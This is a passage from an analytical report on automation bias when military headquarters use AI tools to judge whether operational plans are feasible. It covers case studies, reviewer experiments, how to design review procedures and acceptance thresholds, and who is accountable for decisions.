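People learned which chatbot to trust when they received feedback, but without it they gave an always-wrong chatbot at least as much weight as an always-right one. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another of the experiments, people relied on chatbots 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time, and flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion. Military staff might likewise be more easily persuaded by a planning tool that opens by praising their scheme as "bold and well-sequenced".

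The researchers chose questions that people found difficult. In a trial run, students picked the correct answer from two options 47% of the time, so they had little knowledge to help them resist a confident argument. Experienced planners should do better within their own field, but most headquarters resemble the study's condition without feedback.

### A hundred infeasible plans

How much these errors matter depends on how many bad plans the tool catches. Suppose a staff produces 100 plans that cannot work. Without a tool, its reviewers would catch 60, and the other 40 would reach the commander. The staff then adopts a tool that flags 80 of the 100 as infeasible and wrongly passes 20.

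If reviewers act on every warning and examine the 20 bad plans the machine passed as carefully as before, they catch 12 and miss eight. Automation bias makes such careful review less likely. If seeing the word "feasible" halves their detection rate from 60% to 30%, they catch six and miss 14. If they also dismiss a quarter of the 80 correct warnings, another 20 bad plans get through.

| Situation | Bad plans reaching the commander |
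|---|---|
| No tool | 40 |
| Tool, with reviewers as careful as before | 8 |
| Tool, with automation bias | 14 |
| Tool, with automation bias and a quarter of its warnings dismissed | 34 |

Even with automation bias, this tool prevents 26 bad plans from reaching the commander. Dismissing correct warnings does more harm than automation bias, because the tool gives four times as many correct warnings as false reassurances. If reviewers dismissed about a third of the correct warnings, the staff would do no better than without the tool.

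Automation bias can cancel the benefit of a weaker tool. Suppose the tool flags only 40 of the 100 bad plans and passes the other 60. Reviewers who catch 30% of those 60 miss 42, two more than they would without the tool, even if they reject every plan it flags. At these detection rates, a tool has to flag at least 43 of the 100 bad plans to reduce the number that reviewers miss.

The plans that a tool misses may also be the ones that people find hardest. If unaided reviewers would have caught 65% of the 80 plans the tool flagged but only 40% of the 20 it passed, their overall rate would still be 60%. They would miss 12 of those 20 even without automation bias, and more with it.

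The halved detection rate in the example is invented but not extreme. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy fell by about a third when the chatbot was wrong, even counting the puzzles on which participants didn't consult it. The example leaves out feasible plans, which matter because false warnings about them waste time and lead reviewers to dismiss warnings, including some correct ones.

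### What happened in four operations

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending and had sent a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew expected an air attack. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's investigation supports the narrower conclusion that the crew misread or misreported accurate data under stress. It is much less clear that anyone considered the machine's advice and decided against it.

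During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people twice accepted a Patriot air defence system's mistaken classification of a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss also blamed the system's overly broad criteria for recognising missiles, the rules of engagement, the Patriot crew's training and a probable failure of the aircraft's identification equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide and lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace.

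Automation bias is part of the explanation, and the Army's training contributed to it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had taught operators to trust the Patriot's software. That made sense for defending against a mass missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. If the system had mistaken even one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe over-reliance as something organisations do as well as individuals. An army that ordered its officers to act on any green rating would create the same problem with planning software.

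Accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, conflict on what the reviewers did. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who recalled spending about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using a system that identifies militants on its own. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the account of reviews lasting only seconds is probably wrong. In their view, the approvals reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

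An officer who approves a target because the machine seems reliable is showing automation bias. If a commander knows about a 10% error rate and approves the targets anyway, the commander is accepting risk, and a more attentive reviewer would not change that policy. Both may have happened, but without records of what reviewers saw, how long they spent and how often they overruled the system, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

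On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the Pentagon had not released findings from its investigation, which it described as ongoing. Most public information about AI's role comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg News.

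Those officials said the problem began with outdated intelligence. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed that walls, separate entrances and a playground had been added years earlier. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. Time was also short, since American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

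The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps plan strikes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some staff at US Central Command relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If they are right, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody or something had checked the intelligence. This would be an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

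Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* instead attributes the strike to people working with outdated information. The accounts are compatible if staff failed to update the database and others then assumed that the software would catch the mistake. The New Indian Express points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. No published investigation has established that the strike would have been cancelled if the staff had worked without Maven.

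Minab was a targeting error, but the same software also helps plan operations. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in March that Maven had generated courses of action for American strike units in the war, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A planner who expects such a system to flag an outdated bridge survey could make the same mistake officials described at Minab.

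## Setting up the review so that the human check works

A headquarters that adopts an assessment tool has to decide what its reviewers will see, in what order, and how much time they will have. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments on doctors and online volunteers. Several measures that reduced automation bias in those experiments also led people to reject more good advice.

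### Recording an estimate before seeing the score

An officer who sees the AI's feasibility estimate before reading a plan may settle near that figure whatever the plan contains, an effect called anchoring. Asking for the officer's own estimate first should weaken this effect. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 doctors, who diagnosed written cases using a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered before seeing it, compared with 75% without the AI.

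The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect differences much below 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. They also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds instead of 688), though this could be chance.

These results only weakly support showing a feasibility score first. The AI alone scored 87%, at least as well as the doctors who used it, so anchoring on its answers usually helped them. Nobody has shown that feasibility scores are that accurate.

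Recording officers' estimates before they see the tool's also lets the staff compare the two and see how far the tool moves the officers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this shift in pathologists, who on average moved about halfway from their first estimate to the AI's. An officer who started at 45%, saw a score of 85% and moved halfway would end at 65%. The pathologists anchored more strongly on the AI's estimates under time pressure.

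The form should include a "cannot judge" box, and officers should fill it in before they see the score. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports an experiment in which people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. Putting money at stake raised the rate with AI advice only to 7%.

The staff should also keep the officers' estimates out of the tool's input, because a tool that is given the operations officer's estimate may repeat it. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI answered first and 48% of the time when it had the doctor's answers.

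Working through the evidence first may not make people better reviewers later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study of health claims in which some people saw the AI's answer first and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 participants judged new claims without the AI's answers. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and possibly slightly worse.

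### What the score should look like

A displayed probability is useful if it helps reviewers tell right advice from wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), four groups of about 22 people received advice that was right 66% of the time, with confidence scores that differed in how well they separated right advice from wrong. Better separation led to better decisions, and the groups' final accuracy ranged from 67% to 78%. A fifth group also reached 78%, although its AI was right only 55% of the time. A headquarters may therefore gain more from a tool whose scores separate good plans from bad than from one that is right slightly more often.

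Reviewers also need to know something the tool doesn't. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but made no better decisions. They struggled with the same cases as the AI. Similarly, a low score for the electronic warfare part of a plan is of little use if nobody on the staff understands electronic warfare. The paper also reports that hedged wording lowered acceptance without improving accuracy, so "this may be feasible" is a poor substitute for a numerical score.

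People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence if they see enough results. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right from its stated confidence, with feedback after each of 50 trials. At first, those with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones.

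That task was much easier than reviewing plans. The confidence scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time, and participants got feedback immediately. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. A headquarters should correct the scores itself rather than expect each officer to do it mentally.

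Reviewers may also benefit from seeing the tool's track record. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which three of six AI recommendations contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw the AI's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and traffic-light signal for each case based on the outputs of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

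The trial didn't test the track record and the traffic light separately. The traffic light may also work less well for plans, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes, as they did in Kaddour and colleagues' software repairs. A record on similar plans is safer to show than a supplier's overall accuracy. A reviewer who reads "33 of 50 comparable plans worked" learns both the success rate and how much evidence there is, and adding a range of 52–78% makes the uncertainty explicit. None of these experiments tested whether showing a range improves decisions, but adding one takes only a few words.

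*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) suggests expressing confidence as an action where possible. For a staff, "Inspect the bridge before noon" is more useful than "moderate confidence". It also generally advises designers to hide low-confidence results, but in a headquarters that would hide the plans that most need an officer's attention.

### When explanations help

Explanations can make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and written specifications. Explanations made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was right. Their decisions still improved overall because the AI was right 75% of the time.

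Some participants also saw the separate judgments based on the photographs and the specifications. When the two judgments agreed, participants followed the overall advice more, although the researchers had chosen cases where agreement did not indicate accuracy. Disagreement did not change their decisions. A planning tool that shows green ratings for supply, fires and intelligence could have the same effect, even if all three ratings rely on the same outdated map.

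The type of task makes a large difference. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 49%, but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

Explanations worked much better on verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. The group with explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for the other group, but still left more than half uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people.

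A feasibility argument is closer to the logic questions, because an officer can follow its reasoning. But it may leave out a fact the officer needs to check the plan, such as a bridge's load limit, whereas a logic question contains all the facts needed to answer it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking was easier than solving the problem alone.

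A headquarters should ask for explanations it can check quickly, such as a fuel calculation with its inputs and the paragraph each input came from. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, while sources reduced that reliance and helped people use correct answers.

### Prompts that slow reviewers down

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept advice, for example by delaying the answer or requiring a response to a question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AI-written plans for writing tasks. The 214 participants reviewed five plans, three of which contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps). One group had to identify an assumption behind a step, a second had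 to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The assumptions group missed the fewest errors, but it did significantly better only than the what-if group, not the group without prompts. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, the assumptions prompt roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt, so the two results point in opposite directions. Users considered the what-if prompt more helpful, although its users missed the most errors. Neither prompt measurably increased overall workload. An assumptions question is easy to add, but a staff should check whether it helps its own reviewers.

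In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions before and after seeing AI advice. Some of the advice carried a warning, some had uncertain words highlighted, and some gave guidance without a direct answer. These measures reduced over-reliance but also made people use good advice less. Only the warning improved the balance between avoiding bad advice and using good advice, and only on the logic questions. People took significantly longer when the advice withheld the answer. Their confidence also tended to rise more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones.

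Cognitive forcing measures, which prompt people to think before accepting an AI's advice, have worked better than explanations of the advice in some simple tasks. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such measures failed to reduce bias among 373 people.

### Assigning someone to argue against the plan

A commander can order an officer to argue that the plan will fail. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were more satisfied. Later experiments led by Charlan Nemeth and by Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than people told to disagree.

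A staff that has recorded private estimates already knows who disagrees. If the engineer gives the bridge attack a 35% chance and the other officers give it about 60%, the engineer should present the case against it. Assigning someone to argue against a plan is most useful when everyone agrees.

Software can also argue against a plan. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate made one junior group member feel less alone in disagreeing, but another doubted it was worth the effort if the decision stayed the same. An AI told to object will find something wrong even with a good plan, so each objection needs to include a specific reason that an officer can check.

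### How many plans people can read

The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study needed 10 to 12 minutes for each written case, and a battalion's plan is usually more complicated. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes how 32 students at the college used an AI tool to wargame courses of action. They completed nine turns in a day, compared with about two in a game with dice. Each turn took about 20 minutes, including time to review a page and a half of output and ask further questions. Hauck doesn't report how many errors the students found or missed.

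Some tools in the second DASH sprint produced roughly 300 solutions per problem. If checking each one takes 20 minutes, one officer would need 100 hours to check the solutions for one problem. Plans can wait a long time even when they arrive more slowly than the officer can check them. If plans arrive at random and checking times vary randomly around 20 minutes, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 minutes when the officer is busy half the time and three hours when the officer is busy 90% of the time.

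A headquarters can limit the tool's output to the few plans its officers have time to read. It should mark the others "not reviewed" and check a random sample of them, because the tool may have ranked a good plan low. Recording when a reviewer opens and approves each assessment will show whether checks that used to take 20 minutes now take 20 seconds.

### One brigade's division of labour

Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie helped the 3rd Brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division use AI during an exercise in Louisiana. In their account for West Point's Modern War Institute, the plans officer developed the courses of action at a map with the commander and the operations officer. AI tools extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order and drafted the brigade's orders. Once, the plans officer and his colleagues explained a defensive operation aloud for 20 minutes,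 and the staff had a draft order 30 minutes later.

The brigade's executive officer also used AI to question the plan, for example by asking what would happen to artillery support if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. Officers then discussed the questions in a meeting. The brigade produced three complete orders, each in about 23 hours.

Section chiefs found wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), invented control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains recommend naming the person who must validate each type of product, keeping one authoritative version, and practising without the tools in case the connection fails.

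The account shows that a brigade can fit this kind of checking into a 24-hour planning cycle, and it provides realistic errors for testing other staffs. It can't show what share of errors the officers caught, because nobody knows how many they missed. The captains credit training and discipline, but they were describing their own work and had no comparison brigade. The exercise also used connected, unclassified systems, and the account doesn't mention feasibility scores.

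Keeping people in charge of writing the plans helped because they formed a view before the software flagged possible problems. But officers can be too optimistic about plans they wrote themselves, so someone outside the planning team should also review the plans.

### Whether training works

Teaching people about AI does not reliably stop them from relying on it too much, and can make them reject more of its correct advice. In a 2025 experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, high-school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and its limits. The text did not significantly reduce how often they followed ChatGPT's wrong suggestions on mathematical puzzles, and they ignored more of its correct ones. Other lessons may do better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that one lesson improved how students managed their use of AI in a science task.

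Longer courses do not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output. Those who received wrong recommendations in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received unaltered recommendations. If the loss came entirely from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

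Experience has mixed effects on how people use AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with only 20 trainee radiologists, the AI's estimates influenced senior trainees much less than junior ones. But in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors made more mistakes than lay participants when the AI's suggestion was right, in three of the four display formats. Senior officers may likewise be better at resisting false reassurance but worse at accepting correct warnings.

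Practice with feedback has the best evidence for reducing both kinds of error, although Li and Steyvers used a simple task. A planning course could give officers 50 short assessments, including both false reassurances and correct warnings, and reveal after each one whether the tool was right. CSET recommends that units using AI for operational decisions recertify regularly and each appoint an officer to record the software's faults and its users' mistakes.

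### Testing the reviewers

The trial of AI-trained doctors is a useful model for testing a staff. Qazi, Ali and colleagues set out its protocol in *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The researchers planted errors in half the recommendations, let the doctors decide whether to consult the AI, and had experts grade the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. A staff can do the same in exercises, but it needs to plant correct warnings as well as wrong assessments. Suppose reviewers see 100 assessments:

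| Tool's assessment | The plan | Cases | Reviewers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Cannot work | 20 | 11 passed |
| Not feasible | Cannot work | 20 | 5 warnings dismissed |
| Feasible | Sound | 40 | 4 rejected |
| Not feasible | Sound | 20 | 8 rejected |

The reviewers caught nine of the 20 false reassurances, or 45%, and dismissed a quarter of the correct warnings. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%.

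Some of the bad plans may have passed because their flaws were hard to see, so another group of officers should review the same plans without the tool. If that group passes seven of the 20 plans in the first row, the tool's reassurance probably explains about four of the 11 failures. The two groups should then switch roles on a new set of plans, in case one is better at reviewing.

Reviewers who expect many traps will check harder than usual. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes Thomas Dratsch's experiment with radiologists, in which the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A staff can make its test more realistic by spreading the planted errors over several exercises. If one assessment in 20 is wrong, the staff will need 400 assessments to include 20 errors. Officers should learn the results after each exercise, and the staff should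 remove every planted assessment before anyone can act on it.

### A sample assessment

This is how a one-page assessment of the bridge attack might look, with invented figures:

| Item | Assessment |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Attack over the bridge today or wait two days for the ford. The town has food for a week. Decide by 14:00. |
| **Success means** | By 20:00, at least 30 of 60 vehicles are in the town and supply trucks can use the road behind them. |
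| **Chance if the assumptions hold** | 66% (plausible range 52–78%), corrected from the tool's score of 85%. |
| **Track record** | 33 of 50 exercise attacks that this version scored at 80–90% succeeded when their assumptions held. None used a damaged bridge. |
| **Assumptions** | The bridge can carry the heaviest vehicle, no more than one enemy company defends it, and smoke and fire support arrive. The staff sees an 80% chance that all three hold. |
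| **Overall chance** | About 53%, if the attack fails whenever an assumption is wrong. |
| **Officers' overall estimates, made before seeing the score** | Operations 60%, logistics 55%, engineer 35%. |
| **Case against the plan** | The engineer's last bridge survey is nine days old, and shells have landed near the bridge since then. |
| **Expected losses** | About 20 vehicles. |
| **Residual risk** | High. Only the brigade commander may accept it. |
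| **Not checked** | Enemy reserves east of the town and the effect of radio jamming. |
| **Next step** | Engineers can inspect the bridge by 13:00. If it cannot carry the heaviest vehicle, do not attack with this plan. |
| **Review** | Three officers spent 25 minutes each on version C of the plan and finished at 11:40. |

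## Deciding how much weight the score may carry

A brigade commander who reads that assessment sees a 53% chance of success and a high residual risk. Whether 53% is good enough depends on what the brigade would gain from success and lose from failure, which a feasibility score does not include.

### The acceptance threshold

Let G be the gain if the plan works and L the loss if it fails, both measured against not acting. If the chance of success is p, the plan's expected value, meaning its average result over many such decisions, is:

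> pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L), so a commander who wants to gain on average should proceed only above that threshold. If L is four times G, the threshold is 80%.

If success gains G and failure loses 4G, a plan needs more than an 80% chance of success to have a positive expected value. A score of 90% is above that threshold, but in the 200-plan exercise record, only 70% of the plans scored 90% worked. Using 70% instead of 90% changes the expected value from 0.9G − 0.1 × 4G, or +0.5G, to 0.7G − 0.3 × 4G, or −0.5G.

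Few commanders could put figures on G and L, but they need only the ratio. They can ask how many successes would make up for one failure:

| Successes that make up for one failure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One | 50% |
| Two | 67% |
| Four | 80% |
| Nine | 90% |
| Ninety-nine | 99% |

Overconfidence changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the true chance of success and the score. If a plan scores 90% but its true chance is 70%, it passes a threshold of 50% and fails one of 95% on either figure. Commanders should choose the threshold before they see the score, so that they aren't tempted to pick one that the plan passes.

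With a 53% chance of success, the bridge attack is worth making only if the loss from failure would be less than about 1.1 times the gain from success. The 53% is uncertain. The track record is consistent with a 52% to 78% chance of success if the assumptions hold, and an 80% chance that they hold lowers the overall range to about 42% to 62%. If the commander's threshold is in that range, the score can't show whether the attack is worth making. Changing the plan may help more than refining the estimate. If a reserve force and a covered route back would cut the loss from four times the gain to an amount equal to the gain, the threshold would fall from 80% to 50%.

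The designers of a tool that reports colours have already chosen a threshold. If it turns green at a 60% chance of success, they have assumed that a failure does 1.5 times as much harm as a success does good. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns that a system's design can hide political choices from commanders. If the tool reports the probability instead, the commander chooses the threshold.

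### Losses, law and the value of waiting

A 1% chance of losing 1,000 soldiers has the same expected loss as the certain loss of ten. Treating the two as equal may be reasonable for a commander who will make many similar decisions and can recover from a failure, but it is a poor guide for a country with only one fleet. Commanders can set a separate limit on the chance of a catastrophic loss, for example by refusing any plan with more than a 2% chance of destroying the battalion, but few tools will have a long enough record to show that a plan meets that limit.

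The law of armed conflict also prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, even if they have a 99% chance of success. Legal advisers therefore need to review the plan separately from the score.

The rule compares a plan with doing nothing, but the commander may have a better plan available later. Suppose a failure does as much harm as a success does good. Attacking over the bridge today would then be worth about 0.06G. If waiting two days for the ford would raise the chance of success to 70%, that attack would be worth 0.4G. Waiting is better unless two more days of siege would harm the town by more than 0.34G.

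A short delay to gather information can also be valuable. Suppose the bridge's strength is the only doubtful assumption and a failure loses 1.5 times what a success gains (G). The attack then needs a 60% chance of success to break even, but has only 53%. Engineers can inspect the bridge by 13:00, with an 80% chance of finding it sound, which would raise the attack's chance of success to 66%. Inspecting first and attacking only if the bridge is sound is worth 0.12G on average, while attacking without an inspection is worth −0.18G.

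### Five uses and the evidence each needs

A headquarters can allow some uses of a tool and forbid others, and ask for more evidence where a mistake would do more harm.

| Use | Evidence needed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting questions | Officers find the questions worth their time | Staff take the tool's silence as reassurance |
| Checking arithmetic | Ordinary software gives the same answers, and every input has a date and a source | Outdated inputs |
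| Screening out bad plans | Detection and false-alarm rates for each type of planted flaw | The commander never sees a good plan |
| Ranking plans | Higher-ranked plans for the same type of mission work more often | Staff act on differences that are only noise |
| Supporting acceptance of high risk | Corrected scores match results near the commander's threshold, and reviewers catch planted errors | The true risk is far above the stated one |

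Using a tool to prompt questions requires the least evidence because officers can judge each question on its merits. A question about when engineers last surveyed the bridge is useful even if the tool's 85% feasibility score is worthless. The staff can hide the score for this use.

Supply calculations are a sensible next step. The CSET study *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) argues that AI could speed up ammunition resupply and air sortie planning, and reduce the staff both tasks need. Planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours. Much of that work is matching aircraft, crews and munitions to tasks, and other software can check the matches.

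Screening is riskier because it can remove good plans. If a tool wrongly rejects 10% of sound plans and a staff has three sound courses of action, it has a 27% chance of rejecting at least one. Until this error rate is known to be low, the tool should only mark plans for closer review, and an officer should decide whether to discard them.

Evaluators can test a tool's rankings by running pairs of plans for the same mission in exercises and counting how often the higher-ranked plan does better. This takes many pairs. Even if the higher-ranked plan does better in 20 of 30 pairs, ranking by coin toss would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

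Supporting a high-risk decision takes far more evidence. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and plans with a corrected score of 85% succeed 85% of the time. The staff would need about 200 results at that score alone to be reasonably sure the true rate is above 80%. Nobody has published a record like that for military plans. Until one exists, a headquarters can delay a plan for further checks when the score is low, but still require all the usual evidence when the score is high. It will miss some opportunities when the tool is too pessimistic, but it won't approve a dangerous plan solely because of a mistaken high score.

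### The case for relying on scores

People are often poor judges too, as the overconfident officials in Friedman's study showed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to mistakes that military staffs made despite elaborate procedures, such as NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. On this view, a tool only has to be better than the process it replaces.

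Commanders should compare the tool's score with their staff's own estimate, but few can do this well because their headquarters haven't measured how accurate the staff's estimates are. Suppose the tool gives a new plan a corrected score of 70%, and plans with that score have worked in 70 of 100 comparable exercises. The staff, which has no record, gives the plan 85%. A commander with a threshold of 80% should lean towards the tool's figure unless the officers have relevant information that the tool lacked. If the staff also records its estimates in each exercise, the commander will eventually know which to prefer. Canadian intelligence analysts were very well calibrated, so some staffs may prove better than the software.

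Delay also causes deaths, and this argument against review is strongest when the review is slow and rarely finds anything. Suppose a three-hour review gives the defenders time to dig in and lowers the chance of success from 70% to 65%. If a failure loses as much as a success gains (G), the delay lowers the plan's expected value by 0.1G. The review makes up for this if, for every ten plans reviewed, it stops more than one that would have failed. A headquarters that has tested its reviewers with planted flaws can estimate whether they meet that threshold.

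Automation could also make headquarters safer by making them smaller. A proposal in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, would cut the staff who produce information and keep most of the experienced officers who challenge it. A smaller command post gives off fewer signals and can move more easily, so it is harder for an enemy to find. The commander would still decide how much risk to accept. The proposed trial in one headquarters could also measure whether the smaller staff catches fewer errors.

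### The case against

Feasibility scores for large campaigns are hard to trust because there are few outcomes to check them against. People's estimates have the same problem, since no general has commanded dozens of comparable campaigns. A commander should therefore give less weight to both and prefer plans that leave a way out if the estimate is wrong.

Opponents also adapt. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, draws on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz to argue that no one can predict the effects of an action with certainty, because each side reacts to the other. He also doubts that calculations can capture morale or the will to fight. But he acknowledges that the analyst Christopher Lawrence used a database of 752 battles from 1904 to 1991 to show that measures such as force ratios help explain who wins.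 Uncertainty about the enemy is a reason to lower confidence in any estimate, whether it comes from software or an officer. Deception is a more specific danger to software, because an enemy who learns what a tool responds to can feed it decoy formations and false signals.

In Gallitelli's account of Vietnam, Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and units exaggerated their counts to please their superiors. In a later survey, only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. Planners could similarly learn to aim for a high score. Suppose a plan's average score is 70%, individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the commander requires 80%. A single run has about an 11% chance of reaching 80%, but a staff that scores the plan ten times and reports the highest result has about a two-thirds chance. The headquarters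 can prevent this by logging every run and reporting the average.

### When many staffs share one model

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which staffs that use similar models lose the variety of views they need to notice deception or surprise. They argue this without measurements from military staffs. The closest evidence is Kaddour and colleagues' software study, in which models from three companies usually agreed about whether a repair would work, and were usually wrong when they agreed.

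Suppose ten headquarters each have a 10% chance of misjudging an enemy's new tactic. On average, one will be wrong whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong at once is about 0.2%. If all ten use the same model and repeat its mistakes, the chance that at least five are wrong at once is 10%. An army can often recover from one failed attack but may not be able to recover from ten on the same day.

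Shared models also weaken checks between levels of command. If a battalion and its brigade both rate the bridge attack at 85% using the same software, the second rating adds almost nothing to the first.

However, using different models everywhere will cause more failures overall if the alternatives are wrong 15% of the time instead of 10%, even if fewer happen together. Ten headquarters that share one model can also pool their exercise results and test it ten times as fast. A reasonable compromise is to share the model and its record but have at least one headquarters prepare its estimate without the model. Before a large operation, commanders should also compare the assumptions behind the plans, since the same mistaken assumption may appear in all of them.

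### Who answers for the decision

A commander who signs an AI assessment takes responsibility for a judgment that nobody on the staff made. Commanders have always signed other people's estimates, but they can question the officer who made one, and the army can retrain or dismiss an officer who was careless. When an AI assessment is wrong, the software's supplier, the people who keep the data and the reviewers can all blame one another.

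Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose written records of how commanders reached their decisions. They also fear that officers who habitually defer to software won't develop judgment of their own. They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60–80% of the time even when the advice was wrong. That range doesn't hold everywhere. The West Point cadets switched to wrong AI advice in only about 8% of the trials where they received it. But the concern about officers' judgment is reasonable, and a staff can address it by planning some exercises without the tool.

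Responsibility is easier to trace if each person signs for something specific. Evaluators can sign for the tool's track record, the logistics officer for the fuel figures, and the commander for the threshold and the decision to proceed. The commander can fairly answer for the risk only if they received the evidence about the tool. For high-risk products, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) recommends that the person who owns the risk have access to information about how the AI was built, used and tested.

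### American policy

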